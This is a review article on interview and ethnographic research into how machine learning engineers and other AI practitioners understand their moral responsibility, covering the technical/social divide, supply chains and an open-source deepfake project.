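# Ethnographic and interview studies of how machine learning engineers understand their moral responsibility

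## What the studies ask, whom they study and what they can show

Anthropologists, sociologists and specialists in human-computer interaction study how machine learning engineers and others who build artificial intelligence (AI) understand their moral responsibility. They interview these practitioners, survey them and sometimes watch them at work. In this field, "practitioner" means anyone who builds or studies AI systems as a job, from research scientists to product and design staff. Most of the studies date from 2019 or later.

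The question behind all these studies is which harms the builders of AI think they must answer for. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers. One had no time set aside in a normal week for responsible AI, the label companies use for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. "This is not part of the work," he said, or at least nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

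### Causing a harm, taking the blame, having a duty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies them to software. A person has causal responsibility for a harm when something they did helped cause it. They are liable when they also broke the law, typically through carelessness or intent, and others may then punish them or make them pay. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, such as a lifeguard's duty to watch the water, and it exists before anything has gone wrong.

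In ordinary engineering, someone can help cause a harm without being at fault, for example by writing a sound piece of free code that a stalker later builds into a tracking app. A tester who skips a required check has failed in a duty even if the product works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), lists conditions that most philosophers accept for holding a person morally responsible: the person had some control over the outcome, could consider what might follow, and was free to choose. The entry also distinguishes looking back to find who was at fault from looking forward to decide what someone ought to do. The engineer with no time in his week was looking forward, because he was talking about what belonged on his list of tasks and who could put it there.

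Both kinds of responsibility get harder to assign when many people contribute. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials shape a policy that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the problem to computing and identified three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as normal, they blame the computer, and software owners enjoy their rights without matching liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited all four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

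In an invented example, five people contribute to a tool that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays. A university researcher publishes a training method. A volunteer uses it to train a general image model and releases the model for free. A data engineer at a medical software firm collects X-rays from two hospitals with new machines. Her colleague, a machine learning engineer, adapts the volunteer's model to those images and finds that it misses 5 tumours in every 100. An installer then sets the tool up at a clinic with a much older machine, where it misses 20 in every 100, 15 more than in the firm's test.

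All five people helped to cause the fifteen misses, but blame is harder to assign. The researcher and the volunteer could hardly have known about the clinic. The data engineer knew that her images came from new machines but not where the tool would be used, and the installer knew the age of the clinic's machine but not where the images came from. If nobody's job description included a duty to test the tool on the clinic's own equipment, each of the five can truthfully say "that was not my job." That does not settle whether the speaker helped to cause the harm or whether the role should be wider.

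Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that such cases are less hopeless than they look. He first describes the failure more narrowly. It is hard to say who is responsible for fifteen missed tumours, but only a few people could be responsible for the fact that nobody tried the tool on this machine before switching it on. He also limits the excuse of ignorance, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. Even so, he concedes that the blame individuals deserve often adds up to less than the harm. To prevent future failures, he proposes that an organisation name particular people to oversee its structure and hold them accountable if they do not. He notes the irony that this addresses the problem of many hands by involving more people. In the X-ray case, the organisation could name one person to approve a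 test at every new site.

The same difficulty has arisen in real systems since at least the 1980s, when a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, weak testing, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, the engineers who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any one person. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that many of those involved could have acted differently, so the difficulty of finding the right person does not mean that nobody was responsible.

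Thompson also writes that when many people contribute to an outcome, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see that they do. This is a psychological claim, so philosophical analysis cannot establish whether it holds for machine learning engineers, and researchers have to interview or observe them to find out.

### Asking engineers and watching them

Researchers in this field mostly use semi-structured interviews, which have a fixed list of themes but leave the interviewer free to follow up on what the person says. Widder and Nafus talked to most of their participants for about an hour by video or telephone. They recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from other participants, and 26 of the 27 were men. Such interviews can show what an engineer considers part of the job and the reasons they give, but they are much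 weaker evidence of what the same engineer does in the days before a release.

The sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and that many interviewers and survey researchers commit the "attitudinal fallacy" of inferring behavior from talk. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, describes the reply from defenders of interviewing that talk is a kind of action and that people's stories are central to how they understand themselves. This reply has some force for the study of moral responsibility, since giving an account of oneself is a large part of answering for a harm. But an engineer's report that his team tests for bias is still not evidence that the team does.

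The wording of interview questions also affects the answers. In *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, Barocas and Boyd (2017) found that many data scientists, when pressed about "ethics", replied "this is not my area". Yet the same people spent their days deciding whether incomplete data represented the population fairly, how many errors were tolerable, and when to give up some accuracy for a model they could explain, and they called this being good at the job. An interviewer who asks about ethics may therefore conclude that people are indifferent when asking about error rates would have shown that they take considerable care.

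A survey can put the same questions to many more people than an interview study can, which allows counts and comparisons between groups. But it cannot follow up a puzzling answer, and its results depend on how the questions are worded and who replies. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about the value of research with human subjects, then interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through one conference and paid nobody. At least ten of the 17 interviewees already had direct or related experience of such research, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteered for a second conversation probably already cared about the subject. Studies of responsibility face the same risk. One of Widder and Nafus's participants began by apologising that his "very simple" project had little to offer research on ethics,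 and studies miss the views of engineers who feel the same way and decline to take part.

Workshop studies give a group a task, such as working through an ethics checklist or sketching a new tool. They show how people in different jobs argue with one another and which steps of a proposed procedure are hard to carry out. But the organisers choose the subject, participants don't face the deadlines they have at work, and junior staff may speak carefully in front of their managers.

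Ethnographers spend a long time with a group, watching its work as well as asking about it. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), a recent example, is a sociology dissertation on computer vision that focuses on the collective work of making such systems function. An observer can notice things that nobody would think to mention in an interview, such as a worry that someone raises in a meeting and the others let drop. This kind of study takes months and covers few sites. Companies have to agree to be observed, and those that do may differ from those that refuse. Ethnographers also still have to infer belief from conduct, and an engineer's silence in a meeting could come from indifference, fear or trust that a colleague is handling the matter.

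Confidentiality limits what all these methods can show. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) studied a field so small that it blurred employers, job titles, technologies and locations to keep readers from recognising participants. This protects people who speak frankly, but outsiders cannot check whether a view is particular to senior staff or to one kind of firm.

### The evidence from industry

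The best overview of the evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026). They reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers dealt directly with people working in industry. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases across several disciplines, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They excluded papers that only tested a tool or an algorithm without studying people, and papers solely about public-sector developers or academic researchers. The reviewers are insiders, since all nine had published studies that qualified and five work at Microsoft Research.

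The field grew quickly, from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024, and it grew mainly by interviewing:

| Method | Papers using it | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (questioning people while they work) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some studies used more than one method. The average number of interview participants is only a rough guide, because Deng and colleagues report a range of 12 to 55 and a standard deviation of almost 26, which is impossibly large for that range and average. The imbalance between methods is still clear. Researchers know a lot about what practitioners say but have rarely watched them work or tested what changes their behaviour.

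The studies also mostly cover the West. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give two different figures for Americans (about 80% of papers in one passage, about 38% of studies in another), but the United States is the largest source in both. Most of the studies concern older, predictive machine learning. Deng and colleagues list generative AI and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, among subjects that still need study. They also call for more ethnography, but acknowledge that access is hard to get.

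Much of this evidence bears only indirectly on moral responsibility. The review covers responsible AI practice in general, including how teams test for unfair outcomes, explain a model's output and write documentation. A study of data scientists who misread the charts from an interpretability tool falls within its scope but reveals little about what those data scientists think they owe to anyone. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a more directly relevant 2024 review of practitioners' views on ethics, which is based on 38 studies.

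In the review's most hopeful finding, Deng and colleagues report that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI. In one of the more strongly designed studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that the issues exist and matter to the organisation, whether or not the person has any responsibility for them. An engineer can become much more aware in this sense and still be certain that someone else should handle the issues.

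### Three readings of "not part of the work"

An engineer who says he has no time for responsible AI may not have seen that his system could hurt anyone. He may have seen it but lacked the hours or the authority to act, or thought it was the responsibility of someone else, such as a manager, a lawyer or the customer. His words fit all three explanations, which call for different remedies. Training might help an engineer who does not see the problem, but it will do little for one who sees it and has no power to act.

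Some early work supports the view that engineers do not see the issue. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury, ignored social and emotional effects, and left the main responsibility with the user. Barocas and Boyd warn against generalising from such findings. The data scientists they met mostly sympathised with their critics' concerns and resented the assumption that they had never thought about them. Barocas and Boyd still doubt that data scientists, or most people, are ready for every ethical question the work raises.

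If engineers fail to act because they lack power, those who don't act should still be concerned. One of Widder and Nafus's participants learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical worries. He agreed with the decision and regretted only that he could not take part in it. His situation is probably common, since more than 120 of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work.

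Widder and Nafus lean towards the remaining reading. Their participants consistently acknowledged harms but nearly always said that dealing with them was a job for people outside their own team. To the interviewers, these accounts sounded like statements of fact rather than excuses. Whether such a view is defensible depends on how the work is divided. In the X-ray case, the machine learning engineer can reasonably leave the final test to the installer only if the installer knows the test is his job and has the information to run it, because otherwise the engineer has handed the duty to nobody.

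An engineer's sense of responsibility can also vary from one harm to another. A participant who did AI research for the military told Widder and Nafus that he wanted more discussion of bias inside the weaponry, which he could measure, but was less troubled by bias in his customers' choice of whom to target. How worried he seemed would therefore have depended on which kind of bias an interviewer asked about.

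## How engineers learn to separate technical work from social questions

Widder and Nafus's participants matter-of-factly described dealing with harm as somebody else's job. Some of that certainty comes from the belief that engineering consists of technical problems and that its social consequences are a separate matter for others. This belief, called the technical/social divide, is older than today's machine learning. An anthropologist found a version of it in AI laboratories in the 1980s, and later researchers have looked for its origins in engineering degrees.

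### What counted as work in the expert-systems labs

In the second half of the 1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in American laboratories that built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a human expert, turned the answers into rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this disease", and coded them. Forsythe sat in on the work and questioned the people doing it.

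In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reported that people in the labs she studied used the word "work" for writing code and solving technical problems. They mostly did not use it for meetings, email, teaching and raising money, though these filled much of the week. Forsythe called such omissions "deletions", building on an argument by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. The deletion of the social means leaving people, relationships and institutions out of an account of how technical work gets done. People in the labs didn't think to mention meetings when they described what the lab did, but they weren't hiding them.

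The builders brought the same selectivity to the experts they interviewed. A builder who thinks of his own work as solving problems in his head will tend to ask a doctor how she reasons, and may never learn that she settles difficult cases by asking a colleague. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine learning researchers use the word "expert", summarises the view that Forsythe found behind this, that knowledge consists of rules that hold everywhere. Expert systems tended to handle the cases their builders had in mind but fail abruptly on others, which practitioners called falling off the "knowledge cliff". Practitioners regarded these failures as a technical fault, but Forsythe argued that their own unspoken assumptions had helped to cause them.

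She was studying how builders thought about knowledge and work, so her findings are only indirect evidence of what they thought they owed patients. Still, builders who don't count talking to people as work are likely to see a question about who might get hurt as a distraction. A more innocent explanation for their view of knowledge is that an expert system could only run on rules. An engineer who spends all day writing rules may describe knowledge that way without believing that rules are all doctors know.

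### Raising objections from inside the field

Philip Agre earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. His memoir of the change, *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), describes how hard it had been even to think of objections to AI's methods. His first degree had required few humanities courses, and halfway through his first year of graduate school he realised that he knew little besides mathematics and computing. He took a year off to travel and read.

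That wasn't enough, because he had absorbed AI's central habit of formalisation, which means restating an idea so exactly that a program can run on it. He tried to read difficult philosophy books as descriptions of mechanisms, and could make little of them. He first made progress when he stopped translating and learned each discipline's language on its own terms.

Agre had come to think that AI was wrong to treat everyday activity as carrying out plans, since people mostly get through their routines by responding to familiar surroundings. When he tried to persuade other researchers, they told him that everyone would believe him once he built a program that outperformed theirs. He often met an explicit rule that the only proper way to criticise someone's system was to beat it on the same problem. A moral objection can't meet that standard, because it doesn't make any program perform better.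 Agre wanted a place for criticism in AI partly because it would also make ethical discussion legitimate.

Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, took up the challenge. Chapman wrote most of Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising instead of planning, and their paper on it drew many citations. Agre attributed this partly to timing, because the American military was becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots. Researchers accepted improvisation as one more technical approach. Agre left it to others to judge whether his attempts to reform the field had achieved anything.

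Agre wrote with hindsight about a field he had left, and he disagreed with it mainly about how minds work. He acknowledged that its members had got machines to do far more than earlier theories of mind had made possible, and he understood why people who had stayed up many nights to manage it trusted their method. No one stopped him from reading philosophy. MIT gave able students wide freedom, and a foundation that supported military research paid him for part of the time. But his objections did not count as a contribution until he had turned them into a program. Agre concluded that a critic who stayed in the field would need a "split identity", with one foot in design and the other in critique.

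### What changes during a degree

Agre could describe only his own education, but the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students at four American colleges and published the results in 2014. Her surveys asked how important the students considered professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern for public welfare fell over the course of the degree. In an article that the technology magazine Stuff republished in 2024, Cech and a doctoral candidate add that the students' concern about ethics did not recover once they started work.

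Cech attributes the fall to a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs. The first is that technical work is separate from social questions. The second is that politics contaminates engineering, so engineers should keep it out of their work. The third is that success mostly goes to those who deserve it, which leaves little injustice for an engineer to worry about.

Cech surveyed the same students repeatedly and found that their concern for public welfare fell, so it is hard to argue that engineering merely attracts people who never cared. This does not prove that engineering courses caused the fall, because history students may also become less idealistic between eighteen and twenty-two. Only a comparison with students in other subjects could separate the effect of engineering from that of growing older. Students' concern also varied with what their programmes emphasised, which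 suggests that teaching has an effect, though some of that link may reflect which students chose which colleges.

According to the article in Stuff, many engineering teachers also feel pressure from students and colleagues to spend limited class time on technical skills. The article cites a 2018 study in which researchers interviewed more than 50 engineering professors, over a quarter of whom placed ethics and social impact outside "real" engineering. Teachers and students therefore probably reinforce each other's priorities, since teachers give ethics little class time partly because students want them to, and students learn from this that ethics isn't important.

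Cech's cohort studied engineering well before the current boom in machine learning. More recently, she and a co-author interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science at a leading American programme. Most recognised that AI could do harm, for example through biased algorithms or the loss of privacy. About a third dismissed ethics classes as "just a box to check off", and one thought that an engineer's responsibility ended with designing a thing and telling people how to use it. But when asked whether they felt equipped to respond to an unethical situation, students often said no. One responded by asking whether the interviewer knew whom to go to. Many of these students lacked training in how to respond to harms more than the ability to recognise them.

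A computing course can teach students to separate technical work from social questions without anyone stating the separation. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) analysed 16 hours of recorded discussion about their own experiences as students and researchers. They recalled an introductory data science assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. One step required students to remove people whose data lay far from the norm. Students then had to discuss who those people were and how leaving them out might harm them, before continuing with the reduced data. An automatic grader marked the work, and the final project ranked students on standard measures of performance.

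A hypothetical example shows how such a ranking favors work on typical patients. Suppose the test covers 950 typical patients and 50 unusual ones, and a model gets 4% of the typical patients wrong and 40% of the unusual ones. It makes 38 errors on the first group and 20 on the second, for an overall error rate of 5.8%. Halving the error rate for unusual patients lowers the overall rate to 4.8%, while halving it for typical patients lowers it to 3.9%. If the teacher has cleaned the test data as well, the 50 unusual patients don't appear in it, and improving the model for them doesn't raise a student's rank.

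Raman and colleagues describe the course from memory and only from their own point of view. There can be good reasons to drop a record, such as a mistyped blood pressure reading. Raman and colleagues complain that the course gave no guidance on when a cleaner pattern justifies leaving people out, so the ethical discussion did not change any of the graded work.

### Everyday decisions in a robotics project

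For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months with engineers on an industrial robotics project in Denmark, in meeting rooms, in workshops and on factory floors. The study is about factory robots rather than machine learning, but she could compare what the engineers said with what they did, which few studies of AI practitioners allow.

Many of the engineers thought ethics was important but irrelevant to their own work. One, who oversaw all robot development at his institute, mimed ticking it off a list as not applicable. He considered a machine ethical if it met the safety regulations. Others also equated ethics with physical safety, which they took very seriously. "We're just trying to solve a technical problem," a software engineer said. The engineers had taken courses on regulation, safety and law but reported no education in ethics.

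When Sorenson pressed the engineers on where ethics might come in, many pointed to the initial decision whether to automate a task, which they said someone had usually made before they joined the project. But she observed them making choices throughout the project. For example, they repeatedly discussed and changed the type of lights that signalled the machine's state to its operators. They talked about how the machine would function, but not how it would affect the people working beside it. Since they did not think of these small negotiations as decisions, they had no reason to look for ethics in them.

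Professional codes were little help with choices of that size. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Sorenson objects that this describes an attitude rather than any specific action. She also traces the codes partly to dramatic cases such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched despite engineers' objections. Such codes prepare one brave person to defy a superior, but the engineers she watched needed a way to bring up the operators' interests while choosing components together.

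In a second round of interviews, Sorenson told the engineers real stories about how robots had affected people's work, and they answered with stories of their own. One remembered a shipyard where welders sabotaged a robot because it had taken over the difficult joints that earned them extra pay. Another had helped automate a small data-entry task for workers who bent sheet metal. Three years later, the workers were still typing in the numbers by hand because that part of the job made them feel skilled. Both engineers accepted that thinking about the workers beforehand might have prevented these problems.

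Concrete cases helped the engineers recognise more issues as ethical, but they still denied that these were theirs to deal with. They thought responsibility lay with whoever had the power to decide. Software developers pointed to the integrators who install the robots, and integrators pointed to the customer or the government. Engineers could sympathise with the workers without feeling a duty towards them. As one integrator said, "Of course I would feel bad, but I wouldn't feel responsible." This was a single project, and Sorenson deliberately provoked the conversations, so it remains unclear whether anyone went on to design robots differently.

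### "Just a collection of methods"

Some AI professionals go further than the Danish engineers and say that the technology itself has no moral side. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a broad study of how people make sense of AI, includes 57 interviews with 44 people, conducted in 2021 and 2023. The researchers recruited from the attendance lists of online events about AI, so the sample includes managers and a salesman as well as data scientists and software engineers. One participant, Edward, described AI as "just [a] collection of methods". He said the Chinese government could use it to track dissidents and other people could use it to monitor whales.

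Edward is right that one method can serve very different ends, but a system built for one of those ends can still have a moral side. A vision algorithm in a textbook may be neutral between finding whales and finding dissidents, but a program that an engineer has trained on faces and tuned to find them in a crowd is not. The claim of neutrality is more plausible for people who work on general methods than for those who fit a model to a particular use.

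When Anthis and colleagues asked about responsibility for AI's effects on society, participants most often blamed the data. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, said that a computer was only as biased as what people put into it. Even if he is right, people decide what to put in, as the students did when they removed the unusual patients in the insurance assignment.

Some developers rejected the excuse. Manish argued that his peers could not "blindly close our eyes and say 'data in, data out.'" Divya first said that no specific group was responsible, but then argued that only developers who knew the data pipeline could get rid of the bias. She tied responsibility to knowledge, which developers have a great deal of, whereas Sorenson's engineers tied it to authority and had little. When a government offered Erik's company a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions,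 he blocked it, apparently against his own interest.

Manish and Divya show that technical work does not always produce a belief in neutrality. The study does not establish how many developers agree with them, because Anthis and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. Participants also consistently said that other people and other institutions should settle trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness. Even Marco, who held a senior position in AI policy, saw his role as giving information to the people who would decide.

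Engineers can also set social questions aside because they think their own part in technology is too small to matter, even if they don't believe technology is neutral. Almost all the Moscow data scientists described in *Algorithms and Automation* considered themselves minor players in the global knowledge economy.

### The case for keeping the two apart

The divide comes partly from engineering itself, not only from a gap in engineers' education. Engineering depends on abstraction, which means leaving out whatever does not matter to the task. A programmer calls a function without knowing how it works inside, and nobody could finish a large program otherwise. Even Raman and colleagues, who felt that habits of abstraction had marginalized them in their field, call abstraction "useful and necessary".

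Specialisation has a similar justification. Sorenson's engineers took physical safety seriously partly because it was clearly their job and they knew how to achieve it. If they also had to answer for employment policy, they would have less time for the robot's safety and would probably handle the policy badly, and nobody elected them to decide it. The engineer who told the shipyard story thought the company could have avoided the sabotage by paying the welders differently. He may well have been right, but wages are for employers and workers to negotiate.

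Some critics reply that technical work is entirely social because engineers always bring assumptions to it. Auyang (2009), in *Knowledge in science and engineering*, calls this a truism, since nobody can think without assumptions. She would rather ask what kind of assumptions engineers make and what reasons they give for their judgments. She concedes that the boundary between technical and social assumptions is not always sharp, but doubts that this makes them impossible to tell apart. For example, whether a weld will hold under pressure is a different question from who should earn the bonus for making it.

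These are good arguments for dividing the work, but they depend on somebody having the information that the engineer leaves out. The robot's designer did not need to set the welders' wages, but someone needed to find out before the robot arrived that it would lower their pay, and the people studying the welders' task in order to automate it were well placed to ask. The expert-systems builders had a more selfish reason to look beyond the technical, because leaving out much of how experts worked led to programs that failed by the builders' own standards.

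Raman and colleagues suggest a way to tell sound omissions from harmful ones. They call an abstraction "grounded" when people deliberately choose what to leave out with the purpose and setting in mind, and "ungrounded" when it removes details that the stated goal requires or puts some people at particular risk. A function that hides how it sorts a list is clearly grounded, but a model that leaves out unusual patients is ungrounded if an insurer uses it to set their premiums.

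## How the division of work moves responsibility to someone else

An engineer can safely leave out a detail if someone else is handling it. In much of the AI industry, that person works for another company, and the engineer may never learn who they are. Widder and Nafus studied how this arrangement affects people's sense of duty. Their 27 participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, ranging from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

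Participants saw themselves as working somewhere along a supply chain, with general research and tools upstream and products in use downstream. They believed that developers further downstream have more control over harm, because a part adapted to one purpose has fewer possible uses. If so, responsibility should fall to the people nearest the finished product, but Widder and Nafus found that those people also passed it on.

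### Three places in the chain

An upstream university researcher developed a general procedure for optimising machine learning models. It worked on almost any dataset, and he called the applications "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked about worrying uses, he could think of "nothing that would concern me" beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun."

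Widder and Nafus object that the researcher overlooked his own contribution, since a better optimisation method also makes harmful systems work better. They are right that he contributed, but this doesn't mean he neglected a duty, because he could not tell harmful users from harmless ones, and withholding the method would have deprived both groups of it. He could have carried out a smaller duty, such as reporting the conditions in which the method fails.

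The engineer who had apologised for his "very simple" project worked in the middle of the chain. He combined existing open-source components into demonstrations to show other developers how well machine translation could perform. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had built it. He said that his audience cared about performance numbers, so he doubted that anyone would check the translations for bias. He also said that any engineer who built on his work would already know what bias was. He concluded that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

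Each of his assumptions is plausible, but the client may be making the opposite ones. A hospital that buys a translation system could easily assume that someone tested it before it reached the market. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) is a case study of language technology in emergencies, where a mistranslation can be fatal. The paper calls it "both unethical and impractical" to leave the burden with the consumer.

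The third participant worked far downstream, as technical lead at a company that built virtual reality software for the defence industry. He had the most control of the three. His company vetted its customers, and someone on the team had met most of them. But program managers acted as a buffer between engineers and customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He still got drawn into customer conversations occasionally, though he said "frankly, I shouldn't be," and the company was changing its process to prevent it.

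He was more alert to trouble from upstream. His product ran on Facebook's Oculus headsets, and he didn't trust Facebook, so he could see how one company's conduct might harm another further along the chain, at least when his own company was at risk.

### Why the duty keeps moving

Since the 1970s, programmers have built large systems from self-contained modules, a practice called modularity. Like a function, a module can be used without knowing how it works inside, so hundreds of people can divide the work on one system. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers extend this habit from code to people, and treat anyone outside their module, including those it might hurt, as somebody else's concern.

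Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, explains that dividing a system into modules scatters the knowledge needed to answer ethical questions, and that people who can't answer a question then find it harder to feel responsible for it. One of the 27 participants, a student building software to detect cancer, knew that the amount of light entering the X-ray machine could affect his images but had no way to judge the effect. "I don't know what the X-ray machine looks like," he said. Better documentation would have helped him only if he had known enough about radiology to interpret it.

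As a product gains users, the people who work on it know less about who uses it. One participant studied the users of a machine learning framework before its public release. He knew the current clients and was confident that none of them did harm, but he expected to lose track once there were perhaps 10,000, and he regretted this. Others treated growth as a reason to avoid discussing ethics. One, whose company was already losing customers, feared that raising ethics with each of them would create a "bottleneck".

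Responsible AI paperwork also has low status. Companies often require an ethics assessment or a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, before they release code. Engineers preferred to work on features that customers would notice. Managers often gave the documents to contractors, partly because "every task can be a trap" that takes far longer than expected. A woman on one team felt that colleagues had pigeonholed her into these "release steps". One participant described a similar problem in academia, where conference audiences wanted to see results and did not ask about ethical steps. The people who describe a system's risks are therefore often poorly placed to change its design.

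Even willing engineers were unsure what they had the authority to say. One worked on a body scanner, and his company's assessment mixed questions about the statistical model with questions about the whole product and business. Answering the second kind felt like overstepping. Another had to explain how his team secured its data storage, which only the IT department knew. At a different company, a researcher who talked to customers thought he could add something to the assessment, but software engineers usually completed it, and he said it "was not my role".

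### Why bias and privacy get attention

Engineers did deal with some harms. Well-publicised failures of face recognition had made bias a familiar topic, and nearly half the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules. Widder and Nafus observe that both subjects can be handled within a single module when a company defines them narrowly. A team can compare a face recognition model's error rates for men and women without consulting anyone else, and record the task as finished. Whether a police force should scan a crowd with that model is a question for the police, the lawyers and the people in the crowd, and the answer might lose the company a sale.

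The military researcher made the same distinction when he worried about bias inside a weapon but less about his customers' choice of targets. This way of choosing problems favours harms that the public knows about and that a team can handle alone. Some of those harms are serious, but teams don't choose them for that reason.

### What reconnects engineers to consequences

The same engineers talked differently about their work when they considered it as employees with a reputation, or as someone's friend. One said his company had cancelled a contract after the press reported a customer's unethical use of his team's software, because a company's moral reputation has "a direct impact on your bottom line". Others worried about their own reputations. Reputation can give a supplier a reason to care about harms several links down the chain, but only if journalists discover those harms and can trace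 them to the supplier.

Contact with users had a more direct effect. The body-scanning team did exercises to imagine how the product might upset someone, then scanned themselves and shared their reactions. They changed the design after pilot studies. The participant who described this credited the trust among his colleagues rather than anything the company had done. Seeing the people in the data could have a similar effect, as it did when one engineer watched a client's footage of garment workers.

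Friends and family asked blunter questions. One participant worked on a general-purpose framework, the kind of product whose makers can most easily disclaim responsibility for its uses. An acquaintance asked him whether his work got people killed by drones. The participant wondered how much he was involved, but admitted, "You can't say it's not true because it is true."

These accounts suggest that many of the participants were not acting out of indifference. They also show that engineers far upstream can sometimes influence how their work is used without controlling every user. One team removed components that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in an image, into face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Anyone with enough skill could still build a recognition system, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

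### An open-source licence as a reason not to act

Commercial pressure might explain everything that Widder and Nafus heard, so a project without corporate backing offers a useful comparison. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 men who developed, supported or used a free program for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. They chose the project because its leaders publicly opposed harmful uses. A 2019 study that they cite classed 96% of online deepfakes as non-consensual pornography.

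The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, change and share the code and requires people who distribute modified versions to offer them on the same terms. The free software movement calls the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". Project leaders treated this freedom as outside their control. One said, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that." By the time of the interview he really was constrained, because changing the terms would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But he had helped to choose the licence that created this constraint, and he left that decision out of his account.

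Participants also rejected technical limits, such as a filter for pornography or a hidden watermark. They argued that anyone could delete these from open code, and that users might move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. Several added that deepfakes would spread whatever the project did, or that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. One participant disagreed about filters. He said most people who wanted to make abusive videos had little interest in how the software worked, so a restriction would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it.

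His argument is stronger than the leaders' because it doesn't depend on a filter working every time. Others in the project were already relying on the difficulty of making deepfakes for protection. They thought most bad actors lacked the skill and expensive hardware to make convincing ones, even though the leaders were working to make the results more realistic and the tool easier to use. That protection did not last, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) documents the rise of accessible generators of non-consensual images.

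The leaders did use the power they thought they had, refusing technical help to anyone making pornography and banning people who asked for it. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one said. Their motives were partly moral, but also practical, since Google had dropped the project from its search results and the code-hosting site GitHub had put it behind a login page. However, one leader sometimes saw evidence of pornographic use in crash reports and tried not to look, because the reports helped him fix the software.

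Widder and colleagues distinguish harms of implementation, which better code or data could fix, from harms of use, which occur when the software works as its makers intended. Open code helps with the first kind because strangers can inspect it for bias or hidden malware, but they can't see from the code who is running the program or why. This distinction helps explain why company engineers found bias easier to address than a customer's purposes.

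A project can publish its code without accepting Freedom 0, the free software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to adapt, but its licence prohibits spreading nude or violent deepfakes. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art, reports that people could still use it to make harmful deepfakes. Such a licence falls far short of control over users, but it lets developers state what they refuse to endorse and gives them grounds to object.

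### When no firm will answer

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examined when fragmentation leaves nobody who can be held accountable for a harm. They reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed their own interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 in technical jobs and the rest in legal or mixed social and technical roles. They marked 23 interview passages about responsibility spreading within an organisation and 24 about it spreading between organisations. One machine learning engineer imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure and suggested that AI developers could do the same: "I am just using someone else's component."

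These interviews support Widder and Nafus, but the two studies are not fully independent. Nguyen and colleagues based their categories partly on the earlier paper. They had also collected the interviews for a different project, and they warn that the passage counts do not measure how common a problem is.

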